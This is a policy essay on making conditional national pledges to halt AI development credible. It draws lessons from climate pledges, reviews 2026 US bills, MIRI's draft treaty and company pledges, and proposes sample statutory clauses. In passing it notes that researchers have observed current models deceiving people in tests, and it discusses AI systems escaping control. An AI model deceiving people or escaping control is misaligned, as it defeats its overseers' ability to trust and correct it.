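- 40%, plus 10 points more if others agreed to the same
- 50%, whatever others did

Only the last pledge made people want more from their own country, and only slightly. Adding a conditional 10 points to a firm 40% did not raise their answers. People wanted less from their own country when the other country pledged 30% firmly and another 10 points conditionally than when it pledged the full 40% firmly. They seem to have judged the pledge mainly by its firm part. Whether they considered the other country similar to their own made no consistent difference. This experiment's combined results exclude Germany because of a coding error.

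The second experiment tested pledges that depended on aid. People chose which of two fictional developing countries should get priority for money and technical help. Each country promised a firm cut of between 0 and 50%, and some promised another 10 percentage points if they received the help. For the same total cut, people generally preferred a country that promised all of it firmly, even though their aid would not change what that country did. A conditional part increased support only when the firm part was already large. This experiment is less relevant to a halt, because the pledges depended on aid rather than on matching restraint.

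In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They preferred firm pledges when the level of ambition was modest, but when it was high, making the last 10 points depend on other countries raised support by around 5 percentage points. People were willing to do what they had been told was necessary even if other countries did not act, but they wanted others to act too if they were to do more. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters at home.

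Many respondents may not have understood the conditional pledges. A test question described a pledge by their own country to cut pollution by 20%, and by another 10 points if other countries acted. Asked whether their country would cut pollution by 20% or 30% if the others did nothing, only 68% correctly chose 20%. If those who didn't understand the question guessed, half of them would have answered correctly, which would mean that only about 36% of respondents understood it. The main results held among those who answered correctly, which is somewhat reassuring, but that group would include people who guessed.

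The experiments did not measure whether people believed the other country. People may have ignored the conditional part because they doubted it, found it confusing, or cared about what the other country would certainly do. The reason matters for a halt law because, for example, stronger penalties for repeal would reduce doubt but not confusion.

Governments seem to respond to actions as well. Aklin and colleagues cite work by Sam Rowan suggesting that countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners only pledged more.

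### When followers respond to a conditional leader

Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, studied conditional promises in a laboratory public good game with one leader and three followers. Players' choices affected their own payoffs. In such a game, everyone benefits from each contribution, but each player would rather let the others contribute.

One study found that a leader's conditional promise may increase contributions if it is credible and if keeping it would make a substantial difference to the followers. Both effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

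An invented example shows why a pledge's credibility and size matter together. One leader and three followers each have 10 tokens, and every token a follower contributes pays 0.4 to each of the four players. The leader promises to contribute 10 tokens if all three followers contribute theirs. A follower who expects the other two to contribute can get 18 by keeping his tokens, his own 10 plus 8 from theirs. If he contributes, he gets 12 from the followers' tokens plus whatever the leader's contribution pays him.

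If each of the leader's tokens also pays 0.4, the leader adds 4, which brings the follower to 16. The follower therefore keeps his tokens even if he is certain the leader will deliver. If each of the leader's tokens pays every follower 0.8, the leader adds 8 and the follower gets 20. Contributing is then worthwhile if the follower thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to keep the promise.

This arithmetic does not explain the finding on disproportionate gains, because a follower's payoff is the same whatever the leader earns. The finding could reflect resentment or suspicion of a leader who profits from the arrangement. This is the finding that should worry a country that leads in AI and offers to stop if its rival does, because the rival may object as Reagan did when the Soviet Union halted its anti-satellite tests.

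In real climate policy, one country's promise may be worth too little to the others. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (Underdal, Hovi and colleagues, 2012) estimated how far cuts by one major emitter would lower the cost of cutting emissions for the rest. Any such cut reduced everyone else's costs and so widened the range of deals that countries might accept. But the savings alone seemed too small to make another country change its policy much. Trading emissions permits could save more, but it would also move wealth from some countries to others. Domestic politics made agreement harder because it tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policies.

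### Europe's offer to cut by 30%

The European Union made the best-known offer of this kind. In 2007 its leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did. According to EUbusiness, they also offered a 30% cut if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU wrote the 20% cut into law at the end of 2008. The legislation also mentioned a larger cut, but an international agreement would not have triggered it automatically. The European Commission would first have had to propose new rules and get governments and the European Parliament to approve them.

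The offer came under the most pressure at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. The United States proposed to cut emissions by 17% from their 2005 level, a cut of only a few per cent from the 1990 level that Europe used. Chaffin and Harvey (2009) reported in the Financial Times that the EU held back its higher target as the conference opened because it considered other countries' offers inadequate. It hoped this would push them to offer more. The conference ended without a binding agreement.

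European ministers then disagreed about what to do with the offer. Ed Miliband, the British climate minister, called it "a very important signal", DW's *Climate priorities* (2010) reported, while the French minister Jean-Louis Borloo saw advantages for European companies in moving to 30% first. Other governments wanted to drop the offer. On 27 January 2010 diplomats decided neither to move to 30% first nor to drop the offer, according to EUobserver. The draft of the EU's letter to the United Nations, quoted in Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010), committed the EU to a 20% cut and repeated the conditional offer of 30%.

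That May the Commission calculated that the recession had made cutting emissions much cheaper. It estimated that a 30% cut would cost about €81 billion a year by 2020, not far above its original estimate of €70 billion for a 20% cut. The EU still didn't raise its target, and it never declared the condition met. In 2014 its leaders agreed unconditionally to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030. Emissions were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy.

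The EU did not break its promise, but it is unknown whether it would have kept it. The offer's terms "comparable" and "adequately" had no agreed measure, so the EU could decide for itself whether others had done enough. It is hard to find a major emitter that raised its target to meet the condition, though we can't tell what they would have pledged without the offer. A conditional offer gives other governments a reason to act only if they expect a smaller cut when they do nothing, and they may have guessed that the EU would make much of the extra cut anyway.

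### From climate targets to a halt

Two rival states can offer each other far more than most countries can offer in climate talks. In the worked example, B's decision depends entirely on whether A will halt too. The small savings that Underdal and colleagues found are therefore a poor guide to how much a rival would value a halt. But deception could also harm B far more than it would harm a country in climate talks, so a promise just credible enough for a climate target might not be nearly credible enough for a halt.

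Public opinion on AI may also differ from public opinion on climate. Aklin and colleagues counted the first answers of 15,643 people, and only 216 wanted their country to cut emissions by less than 10%, so almost everyone favoured some action before hearing about other countries' action. Fewer people might want their country to stop developing AI while its rival carried on. The officials who decided for B would also know more than survey respondents about A's politics and what A's laboratories were doing.

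A firm pledge would often be a mistake between two rivals, although Aklin and colleagues' results could seem to support one over a conditional pledge. If A halted unconditionally under the original payoffs, B would gain by racing. A could instead halt some of its work unconditionally and pledge to halt the rest on conditions, as the EU did with emissions cuts. Foreigners would then see A give something up, but an insincere government might also give up a little to win B's trust. The more reliable lesson from the climate research is that a rival will probably focus more on what A has already stopped doing than on what A has promised to do later.

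### What a conditional offer can still do

A conditional offer can win over legislators who would not vote to halt AI development alone, and perhaps voters too. The 5-point gain in the third climate experiment came at high levels of ambition, where people had the most reason to worry about carrying an unfair burden. A halt would also be demanding for a country, so the gain might be at least as large, though nobody seems to have tested this.

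A conditional law can also show the other side that a deal is possible. Aklin and colleagues give this as one reason to expect conditional pledges to work. Before A legislates, officials in B may assume that no American or Chinese legislature would accept a halt, and so see no point in proposing one. They can learn from a published law which restrictions A's legislators could support and what those legislators want in return. B can then reply with a matching bill or a request for talks, neither of which requires it to stop anything yet.

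In their experiments, Aklin and colleagues surveyed the public, most of whom would never read such a law, but they suggest that conditional pledges may be aimed at officials and interest groups who follow negotiations closely. In B, these might include scientists who already want a halt and keep hearing that A would never agree to one. A's law would not prove that A would keep its word, but the scientists could cite it in reply.

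## Do the AI halt bills and pledges of 2025 and 2026 bind anyone?

By early October 2026, neither Congress nor China's legislature had passed a halt on AI development, though legislators, campaigners and companies had produced bills, a draft treaty and several promises. How firmly each would bind depends on what it restrains, what has to happen for the restraint to start or end, who decides whether that has happened, and what a party would lose by leaving.

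### An American ban with no foreign condition

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and it would pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that advanced AI here means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would cover much more than the newest and largest models.

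Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a bill in which neither the ban nor the pause depends on what another country does. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the government would have to pursue those agreements, but American companies would have to stop whether or not it succeeded. The bill is therefore not a conditional domestic law.

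An earlier Sanders bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, comes slightly closer. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws to protect humanity and workers from AI. Foreign governments would therefore have a real incentive to pass such laws, since doing so could give them access to American chips, but nothing they did would start or end the moratorium on American data centres.

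### Who could end the restraint

Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly staffing the department with people who would write permissive rules, much as Reagan could meet the 1984 condition on anti-satellite tests by signing his own certificate. But the pause would continue if the president left the department empty, so an opponent would have to act to end it.

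The data centre bill sets a stricter condition for ending its moratorium, which would last until a later law "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A safety law that didn't mention the moratorium would leave it in place. As with the National Emergencies Act, this condition guards only against accidental repeal.

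The permanent ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it or changed what it covers, and a small change in wording can greatly alter its scope. Earlier in September, the sponsors' summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A system that matched but did not exceed human experts would have met the earlier performance test but not the later one. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

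Regulators would have wide discretion too. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Researchers have observed current models deceiving people in tests, so a strict department could ban products now on sale, though a lenient one might decide that no existing system qualifies.

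Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. These penalties would give companies a strong reason to obey the law while it was in force. They would not deter Congress from repealing it, because legislators face no penalty for voting to repeal a law. In the terms of the worked example, the bill would penalise companies inside State A but add almost nothing to A's own exit cost.

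The bill is also far from becoming law. Tom's Guide reports that it is still in committee, and the Associated Press gave it little chance of passing in a Congress that Republicans control (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

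Even then, President Trump would have to sign it. The day before its introduction, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He said in the same speech that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", so he may have meant AI in general. But Roll Call also quotes him as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He would almost certainly veto the bill, and his term runs until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which no plausible midterm result would give the Democrats. Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill, either. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

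### Should a country act first or wait?

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Leahy and Alfour share this objection only for limits on the "precursors" of superintelligence, by which they chiefly mean computing power and the AI systems already in use. They think those limits should wait until enough countries have joined, but that each country should ban superintelligence itself now, whatever others do.

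Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors by what a country would give up by banning each. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, a country that bans it gives up a system that could overthrow its own government. The precursors are valuable. Armies have used AI in Ukraine and in the recent conflict between the United States and Iran, and programmers use it for most software tasks. Leahy and Alfour therefore call a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", and say that China would have no reason to stop in response. Such a ban might also fail at home, because companies could build data centres in the United Arab Emirates, or spend the money on better algorithms and run more powerful systems in their existing data centres.

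This last argument also weakens the case for their own unilateral ban. If existing data centres might one day run superintelligence, a country that bans only the finished system has to recognise it in time, while its companies go on assembling everything needed to build it. A rival would learn little from the ban, because it would cover something nobody has yet made and change nothing the rival could observe.

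Stopping first has advantages that Leahy and Alfour don't consider. It gives the rival something to observe and keeps the two countries from waiting for each other. The risk also depends on who is ahead. Trump says the United States leads China by a lot, and if he is right, it could stop for a while without falling behind. Leahy and Alfour themselves say that China has used public access to American systems to make copies that are nearly as strong, and that American companies publish many of their key results. To the extent that this is true, Chinese progress would slow if American companies stopped releasing better models.

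But it wouldn't stop, and Chinese companies would have more reason to do original research. The American lead would shrink the longer the halt lasted, so the case for acting first is much stronger for a halt of a few months than for one of several years. Sanders compares the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake. But if a Chinese system could also escape control and kill Americans, a halt by the United States alone would remove only part of the danger. Sanders seems to accept this, since he also urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

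### A draft treaty that makes leaving expensive

Leahy and Alfour recommend an international agreement but don't draft one. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned of extinction from AI for many years, published a full text in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is built around a coalition led by the United States and China. In practice this works like a start condition, because neither country would be bound until it joined, and the plan makes little sense unless both do.

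The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Members would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. That is a low limit, since 16 of these chips fit into two ordinary servers. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a banned run of that size on a single unmonitored cluster would be very slow. They would reach 10²² in only 18 days, and several hidden clusters working together could be faster.

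Each member would need national laws that ban the larger training runs, make owners declare their chips and give inspectors access. It would also have to prohibit some kinds of research, including work on more efficient training methods. Inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a large training run, because it needs few chips and produces mainly ideas. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

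The withdrawal clause differs most from a domestic statute. A state could leave on a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording also found in nuclear treaties. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It would lose most of what it needed for an AI race, which makes withdrawal both more damaging and less tempting.

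A government leaving the agreement to race for superintelligence would have good reason to refuse. The draft lets the remaining members act against any state that pursues superintelligence, even one that has left. The threat of sanctions might be enough to deter a small country. The others might have to threaten the United States or China with force, and either could doubt that they would use it. The drafters say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

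### Promises without a law

Several heads of AI companies have made conditional promises of their own. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites two from early 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fully supported an attempt to slow development as long as other countries joined in. These statements show that two important companies might not oppose a general halt, but they don't commit either man to anything, because neither said how many others would have to stop or who would check.

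In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

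The argument may well be sincere, and it resembles what Leahy and Alfour say about countries. But Anthropic's new promise, unlike the one it replaced, depends on what its competitors do, and the company itself judges whether its lead is large enough. A competitor deciding whether to slow down could not rely on the new policy, because Anthropic might decide that the competitor was too close behind.

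Dropping the promise seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The company broke no contract and needed no outsider's consent. Some journalists and safety researchers criticised the decision, but a public dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Anthropic's models soon drew more attention, so any damage to the company's reputation from dropping the promise is hard to isolate. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. We can't tell what revenue would have been had the company kept its promise, but customers evidently did not leave in large numbers.

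The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories to less. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's account that month, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It doesn't require anyone to stop training AI models. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who found a serious problem might embarrass a company into acting, and a published audit could eventually give foreign governments some of the information they would need to trust a halt.

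The table compares the main texts.

| Text | What it restrains | What it depends on | Who can end it | What leaving would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Nothing | Congress | The effort of repeal |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | A staffed department with rules | The department | The effort of writing rules |
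| Data centre bill | New data centres | A later AI safety law | Congress | The effort of express repeal |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research | American and Chinese membership | Each member, for itself | Its large chip clusters |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0 | Anthropic's own development | Its lead over competitors | Anthropic | Criticism |
| White House accord | No development, only how companies supervise it | Nothing | Each company | Criticism |

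### Why AI is more tempting than weapons tests

The American restraints on nuclear weapons tests lasted partly because a test brought in no revenue, whereas each new AI model can. During a halt, companies could usually go on selling their existing models, but investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of better ones would lobby for repeal from the first day. The government would also lose tax revenue and economic growth.

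Advanced AI also offers broader military gains than Reagan's anti-satellite missile, which was built only to destroy satellites. An advanced model can help with intelligence, planning, weapons design and computer attacks, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Leahy and Alfour say that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in 2026, is already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A general whose country halted work on such models would worry about a rival that kept going, even if neither side ever built superintelligence.

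Fast progress adds to the temptation, because a short breach can be worth a lot. It also weakens a legal limit on training operations. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't weaken a limit on operations, but some comes from better methods, which reduce the number of operations needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 27 months after the law passed, a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what had once taken 10²⁶, even if the government kept the threshold unchanged.

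A rival would also find it harder to verify an AI halt than a halt in nuclear testing. Other countries can detect the tremors from an underground nuclear explosion, though governments can still disagree about what caused two faint ones. Satellite images can show a large data centre's buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could learn more by examining the chips and their records. Without inspections, a government that expected to go undetected for several months would have no penalty to fear in that time, and might gain its lead before anyone reacted.

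### What if nobody could control it?

All this assumes that the winner could use what it had built. In the Los Angeles Times report, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to cheat after its rival had stopped, because it would expect continuing alone to end in its own destruction.

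The government doesn't have to think disaster is likely. In one version of the worked example, A gets 3 if both states halt, 8 if it races alone and wins, and −20 if it races alone and loses control of the system. These numbers are invented, but they show how the exit cost A needs falls as its fear of losing control grows.

| A's estimate of the chance of losing control | Average payoff from racing alone | Exit cost A needs |
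|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.4 | None |

Above about 18%, A would keep to the halt even if repeal carried no penalty. That threshold would be lower if the disaster were worse and higher if victory were more valuable. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins, taken literally, belongs in the first row. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Someone with that view could belong in any of the other rows, depending on how likely they thought each outcome was.

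The argument works best once both sides have stopped. If A thinks B is racing, it can't escape the danger by halting, because a system that B lost control of could destroy A too. A might then decide that its own engineers would be more careful and that it should build superintelligence first, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Two governments could both believe that superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable and still race, if each thought the other was less careful.

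Fear may not last either, because one purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to learn how to control more powerful systems. If their work persuaded A that the chance of losing control had fallen from 20% to 5%, A would need an exit cost of 3.6, where before it needed none. A government frightened enough to pass a halt may see no need for penalties against repeal, but it would have to include them from the start, because its successors might want to race once they believed the technology was safe.

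## What drafting would make an AI halt pledge costly to abandon?

A later Congress can repeal a halt law, even one with penalties. But drafting can remove ways of abandoning the halt that are easier than repeal, slow a return to racing so that the country gains less from it, and give some people a reason to fight repeal. The sample clauses below are invented and assume an American law with China as the rival, an "Agency" that enforces it, and a limit on "covered training", meaning training that uses 10²⁵ operations or more.

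### Conditions that are hard to fake

The 1992 nuclear clause let any country's test end the American restraint, named nobody to judge whether a test had happened, and had no way of coming back into force. A halt law could avoid these faults:

> "The President may suspend this prohibition if the Agency finds that anyone in China has carried out covered training since it took effect. The finding must be public and must state the place, the date and the evidence. A suspension ends after 90 days unless the Agency publishes a new finding that the training is continuing."

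A government that wanted to abandon the pledge while China was complying would need officials to publish a specific false claim. They might refuse, resign or leak the truth, and that risk makes the pledge harder to abandon. The anti-satellite ban of 1985 constrained President Reagan in much the same way.

The clause should list only facts, not judgements. A 2015 US law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was keeping the nuclear agreement and that continued sanctions relief was appropriate and proportionate. In October 2017 inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, so President Trump used the second condition to decline certification.

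The halt should return automatically after a suspension, because few legislators would vote to stop in the middle of a race. The Iran agreement had a similar rule for United Nations sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even with an automatic return, a company halfway through a training run would lobby hard to finish it, and any models completed during the suspension would still exist.

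### Defining what is banned

The Air Force got around the anti-satellite ban by firing at stars. An AI company might split one large training run into several that each stay below the limit, or find a method that needs fewer operations. A ban on the purpose as well as the method would cover both:

> "No person may carry out covered training, or use any other method in order to build a system as capable as those that covered training could produce when this Act passed. The Agency may lower the threshold for covered training. Only Congress may raise it."

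The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers every toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount that fits that purpose, so a newly invented poison is banned from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty in full. The treaty restricts research that advances AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it leaves room to cover approaches outside machine learning, such as systems modelled on the brain.

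A halt pledge is harder to abandon when a government can't leave it quietly and has to do so in public. The last sentence of the clause is mainly what prevents a quiet exit. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that under the Sanders and Casar bill the head of the new department would adjust the computing threshold every year. A head who disliked the pause could raise the threshold until the pause covered nothing.

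Inspectors can't see a purpose, however. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose and has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it. A halt law therefore needs a numerical limit that inspectors can check. Courts might also refuse to imprison anyone under a vague test of purpose, so it would be safer to attach prison terms to the numerical limit and fines to the rest of the law.

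### Making exit depend on a vote

The Hatfield amendment of 1992 gave Congress 90 days to object to each year's nuclear tests, and the text from the U.S. Senate did not count days when either chamber was away for more than three days, so a president couldn't wait for a recess. But Congress could object only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. He needed just 34 senators on his side to go ahead. Reversing the default takes that advantage away:

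> "Except during a suspension, this prohibition continues until Congress ends it by a joint resolution that names this Act, with a recorded vote in each chamber. The President may not waive it."

Under this clause, opponents of the halt would need a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, usually 60 senators. Each of those legislators would have to vote by name to break the promise. Congress used a similar device in December 2023, when it barred presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress.

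A president can still decline to enforce the law. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The bill passed 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, as part of a larger package. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the order repeatedly.

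### Notice, and the popular vote compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states, restricts members from leaving when they would most want to. American voters choose presidential electors state by state, and almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins there. Members of the compact would instead give theirs to the winner of the national vote. Each state joins by passing the same text, which takes effect once members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, a majority. According to the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the compact then governs an election only if its members still hold a majority on 20 July of that year.

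Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the compact to 18 states, the District of Columbia and 222 votes (NPR, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026). In November Democrats won full control of five more state governments. Freedom Bunker's *The Electoral College May Be The Next Victim Of The 2026 Midterms* (2026) puts the total at 283 if all five join. Pennsylvania has 19 of those votes and Michigan 15, so the compact would fall short if either stayed out. Even with enough members it would face a lawsuit. Worcester's *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying there was "no doubt" that the Justice Department would challenge it.

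A state may leave the compact, but if it does so in the last six months of a presidential term, its withdrawal takes effect only after the next term begins. In 2024, Kamala Harris carried the District and all 18 states that have joined, but Trump won the national vote. If the compact had been in force, its members would have had to give Trump all their electors, and many of their legislators would have wanted to leave. The rule binds a state during the months when it can see that membership will hurt it, but leaves it free to withdraw during the rest of the four years, which makes joining easier to accept.

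For a halt, that moment comes once the rival has stopped:

> "If Congress ends this prohibition while China is complying, the change takes effect six months after the President notifies China in writing. Nobody may prepare for covered training during those six months."

Requiring advance notice mainly works by making it less tempting to resume. Suppose China has dispersed its research teams and needs nine months to restart, while American companies need one. If the United States resumes without warning, it gains a head start of eight months. If it must give six months' notice and companies can't prepare during that time, the first American training run comes seven months after China learns of the plan, so the head start falls to two months. If companies may prepare during the notice period, the head start is three months.

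Proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that a state can leave in time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require six months, and the MIRI draft twelve. In the example, four months' notice would give the United States a four-month head start, while twelve would put China four months ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study.

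Governments have obeyed notice periods and still used them to prepare. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and spent the time designing the largest battleships ever built. The United States gave Russia six months' notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the treaty limiting missile defences, and began building interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the notice ran out. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision a day before the three-month notice period ended. When it left in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. A halt law should therefore require a government that cancels its notice to serve the full period if it gives notice again.

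A notice period in the law can't bind Congress, because a majority that can end the halt can delete the notice clause in the same bill. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* argues that states can be held to a compact's withdrawal terms because an interstate compact is a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. That prohibition doesn't apply to Congress, and no court has comparable authority to hold the United States and China to an agreement.

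The compact's record also doesn't show that its lock would hold. No member has left, but the compact has never been in force, so members have given up nothing by staying in. Daily Kos' *Nevada takes first key step toward joining pact to elect president* points out that states joined through ordinary statutes, which are easier to undo than constitutional amendments. Opponents in Colorado forced a referendum on the state's law in 2020, and voters kept it by 52% to 48%.

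### Ending the halt in stages

Finke would also have an agreement's computing limit rise in steps, so that a halt does not end all at once. An American law could do the same:

> "When this prohibition ends, the limit doubles. It doubles again every six months, and inspections continue until it has doubled four times."

On that schedule, developers could train with eight times the old limit after a year and 16 times after 18 months. China would have that long to respond before American companies could do the largest training runs, which again makes leaving less attractive.

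Staged schedules make it easy to leave the important part until last. In 1994 rich countries agreed to end their quotas on textile imports over ten years, starting in 1995. The schedule allowed them to free 51% of the trade in three steps and the other 49% on the final day. They used the early steps mostly for products on which they had no quotas. A computing limit has the opposite problem, because better training methods make each operation more useful. The first doubling of the limit might therefore allow much more capability than its drafters expected.

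### Paying before the rival moves

A law that waits entirely for China gives China nothing to observe. Congress could put a narrow ban into force at once and make only the wider limit conditional:

> "The ban on superintelligence, and on any training above 10²⁷ operations, takes effect today. The limit on covered training takes effect on the thirtieth day after both this Act and a matching Chinese Act have become law."

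The second sentence prevents a deadlock in which each of two laws takes effect only after the other does. In the first sentence, the figure of 10²⁷ matters more than the ban on superintelligence, because it would make companies give up something they could otherwise build soon. Repeal would also end a ban already in force and backed by an agency, which is harder to do unnoticed than cancelling a clause that has never applied.

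Governments protected the ozone layer in a similar order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up research and cooperation without binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later. Finke would impose a limit from the beginning because AI, in Finke's view, moves too fast for a first stage without restrictions. A narrow ban might also become a substitute for the wider one if legislators claimed they had already dealt with the problem.

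Funding inspectors early costs little and shortens the time in which either side could cheat unseen:

> "The Treasury shall pay the Agency $500 million a year for ten years, without a further vote, to inspect American data centres and train inspectors for work abroad."

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. It has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, although the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force. The clause commits ten years of money because opponents could end annual funding without a repeal, just by blocking the next budget.

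Inspectors also need access. Under the MIRI draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. But the decision needs the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. An American law could let the Agency treat a refusal to admit inspectors as evidence of a breach, though it couldn't force China to admit them.

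### Changing the hardware

Physical changes are the only device here that would still delay a government after it had repealed the law:

> "Within 180 days after the limit on covered training takes effect, owners of large AI clusters shall remove the high-speed links that let their chips train one model together. The Agency shall destroy the links in the presence of Chinese inspectors."

Companies could still use the chips to run existing models, but large training runs would become much slower. If rebuilding takes six months instead of one, China gains five more months of warning. Better methods for training across slow connections would reduce the delay.

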